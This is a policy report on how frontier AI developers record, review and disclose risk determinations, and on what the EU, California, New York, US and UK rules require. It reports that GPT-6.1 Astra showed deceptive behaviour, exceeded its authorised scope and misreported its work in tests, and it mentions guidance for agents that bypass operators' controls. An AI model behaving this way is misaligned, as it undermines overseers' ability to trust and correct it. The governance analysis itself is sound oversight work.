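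In SaferAI's study of twelve companies' frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored each one on whether it provides for an executive whose job is to manage risk. The median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal audit, the employees who check other departments' work. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. These scores, too, cover only what companies put in writing.

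Having a risk officer doesn't guarantee independence. Anthropic's officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. As a partial safeguard, employees can send a complaint to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, or to a board member if the complaint concerns the officer. Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review roughly once a year, but the review will cover only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the people who signed a report were right to sign it.

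### Recording dissent

Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which gives objections a reasonable chance of reaching the decision-makers. Its policy does not require the decision-makers to answer each objection in writing, and without an answer a later reader can't tell whether they considered it or ignored it. For each objection, the record should give the evidence behind it, the decision the objector would have made, the approver's reply, and anything that changed as a result.

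An empty dissent entry may mean that everyone agreed or that nobody wanted to hold up a launch. The record should therefore include how many people the developer asked and how many replied. Some employees will speak more freely if the file gives their role instead of their name. A company's lawyers may worry that a written objection will later appear in court, and it might. But if the company also wrote down a good answer, the record would show that it took the objection seriously.

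Anthropic's August 2026 report included a section with Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model can find errors in such a document, but its review is hardly independent evidence about whether models like it are misaligned.

Outside reviewers can disagree more freely than employees, depending on their terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. When a company can veto a review, the absence of published criticism is only weak evidence that reviewers had none.

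### When a conclusion changes

A second review from METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagrees about the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research, which it says the models had plausibly crossed by then. Anthropic changed its conclusion five days after METR published the review.

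*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. (The article credits a bot as co-author.) The threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
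| August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Leading indicators point to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review | Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed it by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met it, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it, judging by its overall pace and what it expects from future models |

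The last two positions can both be true, as Zinner points out, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. Anthropic's policy allows it to count a doubling it expects but hasn't observed. That is a good rule, since a company that waits for the results will recognise an acceleration only after it has happened. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic admitted that this had already occurred.

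A determination based on expectations needs a particularly good record, because nobody can check it against a test result. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when it expected it. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The prospectus contains the new conclusion but no account of what changed between 2 and 10 November. Anthropic may have had new data, or METR may have persuaded it to change its conclusion.

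METR's evidence shows that it was a close call whether the models had crossed the threshold in July. METR calculates that figures in the private version of the August report imply an acceleration of 1.97, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still lean towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Readers can't weigh this for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

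The missing explanation also matters because some of Anthropic's duties depend on whether it has a "highly capable" model, which its policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. For instance, a heavily redacted Risk Report requires outside review if it covers such a model. The company has met the threshold but its newest model has not, so it is unclear whether these duties apply yet. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications. When a developer changes a determination, it should record the old and new conclusions, the evidence for the change, and the duties that follow.

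### When the rules change

A conclusion can also become outdated when the developer rewrites its criteria. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without clear justification. They point out that unless a developer keeps a change log with reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is adapting its commitments sensibly or quietly weakening them.

In July 2026, Anthropic stopped sharing fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff and instead set a minimum of 200 employees who must receive them. It explained in its log that some information is too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. The change reduces the number of people who can object, but because Anthropic published a few sentences of explanation, readers can decide whether the reason is good enough.

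In an older entry, from October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after the deadline in its policy. The same update lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic explained that short deadlines led to rushed and therefore worse tests. This is plausible, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient would say the same. Without the log, outsiders wouldn't know to question the change, though they can't tell from it which reason was the real one.

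The log is least informative about the largest change, version 3.0, which dropped the policy's unconditional safety commitment. In that entry, Anthropic calls the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to an explanation elsewhere. In July 2026, Anthropic's list of versions included marked-up comparisons for several small updates but none for this one.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves old commitments better. It archives former safety goals with their original wording, so anyone can check whether the company achieved what it had promised or something easier. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method for finding ways past the company's filters that would match or exceed all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting such weaknesses. The entry gives the target date of 1 January 2027, the completion date of 6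 October 2026, and a note on how Anthropic compared the method with the bounty.

A useful log entry also records how a revision affects past decisions. If a developer raises a threshold, it should state whether any model it placed above the old threshold now falls below the new one. The developer can do this only if it kept the earlier evidence.

Developers need triggers for reviewing their conclusions as well as their rules. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used internally, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start with the determination, so a company that decides slowly can publish later. A fixed review date in each record avoids this, and the developer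 can add events that bring the date forward, such as a real attack, better hacking tools or a failed filter.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Much of the explanation in the press came from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done.

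NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved on "model laziness", its tendency to give up when a task became hard. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, a market-news summary, reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model for further training. The table sorts these three articles' contents by the entries a record would need.

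| Entry | In the press | Missing from the press |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | More deceptive behaviour than the previous model in internal tests | Names of the tests, rates and number of attempts |
| Criterion | A bar for scope, authorisation and communication | The level of the bar, and when OpenAI set it |
| Comparison | The model fell short, and its improvements did not make up for this | By how much it fell short |
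| Approval | Jain's explanation | Who decided, and whether anyone objected |
| Reopening | More training of the underlying model | The result that would permit a release |

The press therefore had the decision and a summary of the reasons. OpenAI may well have recorded the rest internally, but newspapers are a poor substitute for a document, even for simple facts. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) describes a cancellation, while Rai describes a shelved model. A company can still release a shelved model, and one sentence from OpenAI about what would reopen the decision would have removed the ambiguity.

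This problem is likely because developers normally write system cards only for models they release. Outsiders get long documents about the models that passed and a few quotations about the one that didn't, although the failures would tell them more about where the bar is. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work in 4% of tasks and a later model does so in 3%. If OpenAI releases the later model, outsiders can't tell whether it met the old bar or the company lowered the bar.

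Anthropic explained a delay of its own more directly two months later. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that chief executive Dario Amodei published a signed post about it on 30 November, so readers can hold him to what he wrote. The company had moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January to strengthen security and alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this. A full record would also list what must be in place before the training begins in January.

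### A worked record for a hypothetical model

The following record is invented. It belongs to another hypothetical developer and covers one hazard from its Model H.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Criminals without expert hackers use Model H to take over small firms' networks |
| Criterion | Set on 11 January 2027, before testing. If the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for success in a simulated attack is below 20%, the model has not crossed the threshold. If the lower end is 20% or more, it has. Any other result means "cannot rule out". |
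| Reason for 20% | Four of six outside experts thought that criminals who fail more than four times in five would usually lose their servers before making a profit. Two experts wanted a limit of 10%. |
| Inputs | The release version without safeguards, with 12 hours and standard hacking tools per attempt. One attempt on each of 40 networks (1–5 February), then one on each of 160 new networks (15–26 February). No refusals and no discarded results. |
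| Comparison | First round: 5 of 40, interval 5.5% to 26.1%, cannot rule out. Second round: 20 of 160, interval 8.2% to 18.5%, rule met. |
| Uncertainty | The testers spent one week on elicitation. Three extra weeks raised the success of the previous model, Model G, from 12 to 18 in 100 attempts, though part of this may be chance. The same increase would give Model H 30 of 160, interval 13.5% to 25.5%, and it would not meet the rule. In the other direction, human defenders would probably stop some attacks that succeeded against the simulated ones. |
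| Determination | Cannot rule out. The developer treats Model H as above the threshold until the review. |
| Safeguards and residual risk | Filters missed 9 of 300 attack requests, interval 1.6% to 5.6%. The limit for the upper end is 10%, so the residual risk is acceptable for general release with filters. |
| Dissent | The head of testing would have recorded "not crossed". Model H met a rule that the developer set in advance, and one older model is weak evidence for overriding it. Reply from the head of safety: the rule should have specified the elicitation effort, and the developer has now corrected it (change log, entry 4). |
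| Approval | The cyber testing team prepared the file and sent it to nine reviewers on 1 March. Seven replied and one objected. The head of safety and the chief executive approved it on 10 March and informed the board the next day. |
| Conditions | All outside users get the filtered version. Staff may run the unfiltered version only in the sealed test environment. |
| Review date | 30 April 2027, after 160 attempts on new networks with three extra weeks of elicitation. Earlier if the filters miss more than 10% of attack requests in a weekly check, or if criminals use Model H in a real attack. |

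Model H succeeded in 12.5% of attempts in both rounds. Quadrupling the number of attempts halved the width of the interval, which was enough to meet the rule. The model would have failed both times under the 10% limit that two of the experts wanted.

With 160 attempts, the rule allows at most 22 successes. Model H had 20, so the determination depends on whether better elicitation would raise its success rate from 12.5% to above about 13.75%. More attempts with the same elicitation would only measure the current rate more precisely. If better elicitation raises the rate to 18.75%, the developer would need almost 4,000 attempts to bring the upper end of the interval below 20%. If it raises the rate above 20%, more attempts would only make it clearer that the model fails the rule.

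The file has to include the first round even though the second is larger, because retesting gives a model another chance to pass by luck. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% has roughly a 3% chance of meeting the rule in each round, and a second round nearly doubles that chance. Model H had 25 successes in 200 attempts across the two rounds, with an interval of 8.6% to 17.8%, so it would also have met the rule with the pooled results.

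The head of testing's objection is reasonable because a developer that overrides its preset rule out of caution might next time override it to allow a release. The reply is adequate because it fixes the rule for later models and ends the exception on a set date. The interpretation of the new test is also fixed. Model H has not crossed the threshold if it has 22 or fewer successes, and has crossed it if it has 42 or more. Any result in between leaves the doubt unresolved.

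Entry 4 in the change log reads as follows.

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Old rule | The interval for success in the simulated attack, with no stated elicitation effort |
| New rule | The same interval, after at least four weeks of elicitation |
| Reason | Three extra weeks of elicitation raised Model G's success rate by half |
| Approved by | Head of safety and chief executive, 10 March 2027 |
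| Effect on earlier conclusions | Model G no longer meets the rule |

The developer had released Model G without filters based on its 12 successes in 100 attempts, which put the upper end of the interval at 19.8%. With 18 successes, the upper end is 26.7%. The testers had known about the 18 successes for months, but Model G's record listed no review date and no event that would reopen it, so nobody had compared the new result with the rule.

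## What laws and codes require

The developer of Model H recorded its reasons, its doubts and the objection from its head of testing. Most laws and codes on frontier AI would have allowed it to write much less. Suppose the developer of the ransomware model had stopped after its first round of tests and filed a two-line report: "The model broke into 8 of 20 simulated networks. It has not crossed the threshold." The table shows how far this report would meet the requirements of each law or code in December 2026.

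| Rules | Legal force | What an authority gets | What the public gets | Is the two-line report enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | A full report, including the reasons for going ahead | At most a summary | No |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | The framework, and a report on each new model | Almost |
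| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | Much as in California | Probably almost |
| US pre-release review | Voluntary | Access to the model | Nothing | Outsiders can't tell |
| UK testing agreements | Voluntary | Access to the model | Nothing | Yes, because no law requires a report |

### The EU's binding duties and voluntary code

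The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models on the EU market. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice as the clearest account so far of what the EU expects.

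Signing the code is voluntary. It gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, must show the European Commission that they meet the same duties by other adequate means.

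The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. That deadline applies to models released before 2 August 2025, including all three whose reports Reed and colleagues graded against STREAM.

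**Acceptance criteria.** The code's measures, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require signatories to define tiers of risk by what a model can do. Signatories must also justify, in their frameworks, how these tiers show that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This fits existing practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that all the company policies METR examined in 2024 used capability thresholds.

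The tiers must be measurable, and the model must still be below at least one of them. The ransomware developer has a single tier at ten break-ins, so once its model scores 14, the developer needs a higher tier, perhaps for attacks on defended networks. It may also have trouble meeting the measurability requirement, because it can measure only its indicator and not the threshold itself. The code does not settle whether a threshold described in words counts as measurable if it has an indicator attached, and this affects many developers' thresholds.

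When signatories apply the criteria, they must include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty and change in the sources of the risk, the assessment, and the safeguards. For the ransomware model, the margin must allow for the possibility that its abilities may improve after the test, that two days of testing with basic tools may have missed some of them, and that gangs may find a way past the filters. The two-line report includes no such margin. A margin of two break-ins would lower the limit from ten to eight and reverse the conclusion.

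The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but gives no formula for calculating it. A signatory could choose a small margin and justify it poorly, but it would have to put the justification in writing, and the Commission could then challenge it.

**Risk estimates.** Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but they can do so in almost any form. The code's examples are a single word such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", and numerical ranges for probability and for damage in euros. This flexibility makes sense because the data for many of these risks are poor, but it makes the safety margin harder to check. If a company rates a risk as "moderate" and its limit is "high", readers can't tell how far apart the two are unless the company defines both words.

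**Reasons for proceeding.** Before releasing a model, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report has to include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision.

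The two-line report fails all three requirements. Many much longer documents probably would too, since Reed and colleagues found no concrete statement like the second item in any of the three model reports they graded.

A Model Report must contain all the test results that matter for understanding the risks. It must explain how the company ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with any human baselines. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. For each relevant test, the company must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. An official could use these samples to see whether a bioweapons test measures memory or planning, which readers of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 could not do.

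If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can accept most of the Model Report up to 15 business days late. The company must still promptly send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. The AI Office may therefore have the reasoning for up to three weeks before it gets the full test results, whereas most public documents give test results without the reasoning.

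A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The code's examples include serious incidents, changes to the model and better methods of testing. Model G's developer left its release decision in place for months after better elicitation had shown that the model no longer met the rule for release. Under the code, that result would almost certainly have required an update, which might have prevented the problem.

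Companies must also update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is about as safe as an earlier model that met certain conditions. Every update must include a change log with reasons for the changes.

**What the public sees.** The AI Office receives Model Reports unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. Signatories publish a summary for the public only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The summary has to describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but the code does not list the reasons for proceeding as required content. The ransomware developer could probably publish its two-line report with a sentence about its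 filters, as long as the AI Office had the full version.

Companies must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but they may wait to compile this information until the AI Office asks for it. This reduces paperwork, but it also lets a company with poor notes reconstruct its reasons years later.

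The code's drafters doubted that the Commission had enough staff to use all this material. In their statement, they backed a call for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and said its employees constantly faced urgent deadlines. They had written the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years.

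The requirements are less clear for companies that haven't signed the code. An annex to the AI Act requires them to document their evaluation strategies and results, including their criteria, metrics and how they identify limitations. The two-line report would fail here as well, because it describes no strategy and no limitations. However, the annex does not mention safety margins or reasons for proceeding. A non-signatory could argue that it must describe its tests to the Commission but need not explain how the results support its decision. The Commission could reply that a company can't show it has assessed a risk without explaining what it concluded and why.

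### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) has a more modest aim. In its findings, the California Legislature says that it intends to create more transparency, but that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The law requires developers to publish rules, follow them, and report certain things. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or require developers to withhold a model that exceeds one.

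California's law places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists transparency about these thresholds among the law's three main requirements.

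Developers therefore have to disclose something about the comparison, but only in general terms. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" these subjects, and a sentence such as "our experts weigh all the available evidence" arguably does that. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't weaken a threshold without giving some reason.

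The second public document is a transparency report, which developers publish with each new model or substantially modified version. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to fulfil the framework. They can put all this in a system card.

The two-line report nearly complies but leaves out the last two items. The ransomware developer could fix this by adding two lines: "No outside evaluators took part. We also applied the malware filters that our framework requires." The four-line report would probably comply, if the developer has to report on this risk at all. Readers would still not know why the limit is ten, or that the testers doubted their own result.

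A large developer has to comply with its own framework, so if the framework promises an explanation of each determination, leaving one out may break the law. Anthropic has made such a promise about its Risk Reports, but whether it is legally binding depends on how far the company treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as part of its legal framework. Making these promises enforceable gives developers a reason to promise less.

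SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer publishes the claim "threshold not crossed" while its internal file records that the test was too weak to support it, a court could well find the claim misleading, because it would give readers a false impression even though each word might be defensible. It is unsettled how much doubt a developer can leave out before a true statement becomes misleading.

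### Which risks California covers

The ransomware model may not fall under these rules. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Without safeguards, the ransomware model would cause an expected $100 million of damage a year, spread over 20 separate campaigns. The definition also covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and in this example a gang directs it.

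The EU code's cyberattack category fits the example better. It covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including significantly lowering the barriers for attackers, and sets no minimum amount of damage. The same developer could therefore have to give the AI Office a detailed justification for a risk that it doesn't need to mention in California.

### What California's authorities receive

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the office in writing. This is one of the few legal duties to report on models that a company hasn't released. However, the law requires only a summary and doesn't specify how much reasoning it should contain. Outsiders can't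 obtain these summaries through public records requests.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

When a developer publishes a document under SB 53, it may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the redacted information for five years. These rules cover only reasoning that was written down, so they do not preserve a developer's explanation of how it got from its score to its determination if it never recorded one.

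California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. Large developers may worry more about bad publicity than about the Californian fine, though a developer that broke several rules for several models could be fined more than once.

### What the Carnegie study recommends

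How much SB 53 achieves depends on how California implements it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which examines that implementation, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims.

Ziosi and her co-authors treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. SB 53 will do little to reveal how developers compare evidence with thresholds if officials accept a framework that says only that experts weigh the evidence. The same wording could produce much more useful documents if officials expect a developer to state how it combines test scores with expert opinion, and what it does when they disagree. But a developer that describes its method exactly may have to rewrite its framework,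 and publish a justification, whenever a test becomes too easy.

They think California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and assessing companies' claims, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. The first recommendation addresses a real weakness. If a summary reports 8 break-ins out of 20 and the limit is 10, an official can check that the result is below the limit, but not whether the testers made a serious effort or whether the limit was sensible. To check those things, California would need either the underlying record or people who can test the model themselves.

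Ziosi led both the study and the Oxford memo on risk evaluation, so their overlapping conclusions are not independent. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The study discloses all of these moves.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

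New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and differs from SB 53 mainly in enforcement. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. None of these differences requires developers to explain how their results compare with their thresholds. A specialised office could ask better questions than a general emergency agency, but this has not yet been shown.

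Illinois goes further with SB 315, which adds audits from 2028. How much the audits improve the record will depend on what auditors have to check. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer whose framework calls for a one-line determination could pass by providing one. If they also have to judge whether the evidence supports the determination, the developer will need to give them a written argument.

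### Washington's accord and unpublished review

The federal government has so far relied on agreement and pressure. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor or committee may ask for better records than a company would otherwise keep. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a signatory can keep only the two-line report without breaking the law.

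A separate process gives the government access to models before release. In June 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for reviews lasting up to 30 days. In an August opinion piece, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. Companies take part voluntarily, but she thinks they probably do so because resisting would be worse for them. While officials were developing the process, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks.

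Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two-line report would satisfy the reviewers, who may want a developer's full reasoning or may ignore it and rely on their own tests. The government also makes its own determination in these reviews, and nobody has to publish the reasons for that either.

De Mooy accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence. She cites export controls on encryption, where officials published the key lengths that mattered but kept their assessment methods secret. Each review would end in release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. The government would have to give written reasons tied to published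 standards, and a developer could appeal.

If the trigger were published, developers could arrange their work to stay just below it, as she acknowledges they can with limits on computing power. She would use a computing limit only to decide which models to examine, and would judge their risk with other evidence.

Federal agencies have been more open about incidents. In October, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported on ten voluntary practices for when AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. They include confirming that the agents are contained before work resumes and notifying the government. Following the practices will give a developer better evidence for its next risk evaluation, but they cover how to handle incidents, not whether to release a model.

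### Britain's work on best practice

The UK has no equivalent of the Model Report. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and its access can depend on decisions made in other countries. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

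On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute set out its plans in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially because risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work with developers on new practices rather than impose requirements, and these practices could later inform formal technical standards.

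Voluntary best practice can still gain some legal weight elsewhere. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate international standards and industry best practice. If the institute and the developers agreed on how to document a comparison with a threshold, a developer in California would have to explain how it approaches that practice, even if it decided not to follow it.

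Some British politicians want binding rules. In November, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's approach. They include the lack of legal powers to get access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop. The committee put the need to define harms and acceptable risks first. California's law leaves that definition largely to developers, and the EU code lets signatories write their own criteria as long as they justify them.

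## What to publish, what to withhold and who checks

The record for Model H fits on one page, and its developer could publish nearly all of it without helping criminals. The supporting files are more dangerous because they contain transcripts of successful attacks, the designs of 200 simulated networks and the nine attack requests that got past the filters. The developer has to decide who may see each of these, which leaves people without access to judge how far to trust those who have seen them.

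### Reasons for withholding

Each of the usual reasons for secrecy covers only part of a record.

| Reason | What it covers in Model H's files | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Attack transcripts, and the requests that got past the filters | The number of successes, the 20% limit and the reason for it |
| Tests that lose their value | Designs of networks the developer will use again | The number of networks, the scoring rule, and an example from a retired set |
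| Trade secrets | Training methods and computing power | Test scores, test conditions and objections |
| The developer's own security | How the sealed test environment works, and its weak points | Whether anyone monitors staff use, and how much of it |
| Legal exposure | Lawyers' advice and customers' data | Test results and the reasons for the decision |

Test questions need protection for as long as anyone wants to reuse them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how MLCommons, an industry consortium, built its AILuminate benchmark with reserve sets of prompts that it can rotate. A developer with a similar reserve could publish each set after retiring it.

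An outside evaluator may also want to hide its questions from the developer, which could otherwise train the model on them. *Position* (2025) therefore argues for protecting both sides' secrets and explores doing so with cryptography and special hardware. This may already be practical for some tests. MINT Research mentions a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute.

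Security is often a good reason to withhold details of how a safeguard works, but not to withhold figures about it. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. Readers can learn from the 10% figure how limited the monitoring was, but an attacker can't learn from it which 10% was monitored.

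Trade secrets are the hardest case, because the same fact can be valuable to a competitor and necessary for judging a risk. A source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says this overlap has led to disputes and redactions. Legal exposure is probably the weakest reason for withholding a finding, since the public often most needs the findings that would hurt a company in court.

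### Marking a redaction

Readers who see a black bar learn only that something is missing. METR assesses redactions by their scope, the stated reason, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material affects any of METR's disagreements with the company. A developer can give most of this information beside each redaction. Model H's developer might mark three redactions as follows.

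| Kind of fact missing | Reason | Does it bear on the conclusion? | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of the 20 successful attacks | Help to attackers | No, because the conclusion uses only their number | An outside reviewer |
| How much more computing power went into Model H than Model G | Trade secret | Yes, because the developer assumes that extra elicitation would help both models equally | An outside reviewer, who could not verify the figure |
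| Kinds of request that got past the filters | Help to attackers | Yes, because the filters may be much worse at one kind than at others | Nobody outside the company |

The last row shows an outsider what to question. The filters missed 9 of 300 requests, or 3%. If all nine were among 30 requests of one kind, the filters missed 30% of that kind, three times the developer's 10% limit.

Anthropic marked five redactions in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, each with a footnote. It attributed four to intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained none and was only commercially sensitive. METR would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security" instead of just "public safety". METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic without helping the public much, but that Anthropic could have released part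 of one with little downside.

When METR reviewed another Anthropic report two months later, it found no marked redactions to assess, but the report's argument relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published. The number of marked redactions is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a report withholds. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) partly addresses this problem by stating near the top that, except where METR notes otherwise, no additional redacted information from the participating companies was important to its conclusions.

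### Who gets what

The table suggests how a developer could divide the record among four groups of readers.

| Part of the record | Public | Outside reviewer | Regulator | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion, determination and reasons | All | All | All | All |
| Scores and test conditions | All but hazardous details | All | All | All |
| Test questions and transcripts | A harmless example | A sample the reviewer chooses | A sample, and more on request | Testers and approvers |
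| Training methods and computing power | The kind of fact withheld | Whatever the conclusion depends on | On request | Staff who need it |
| Security weaknesses | Whether any affect the conclusion | Details, under strict conditions | Those that affect the conclusion | Security staff and approvers |
| Objections and replies | The substance, without names | All, with private interviews | All | All approvers |

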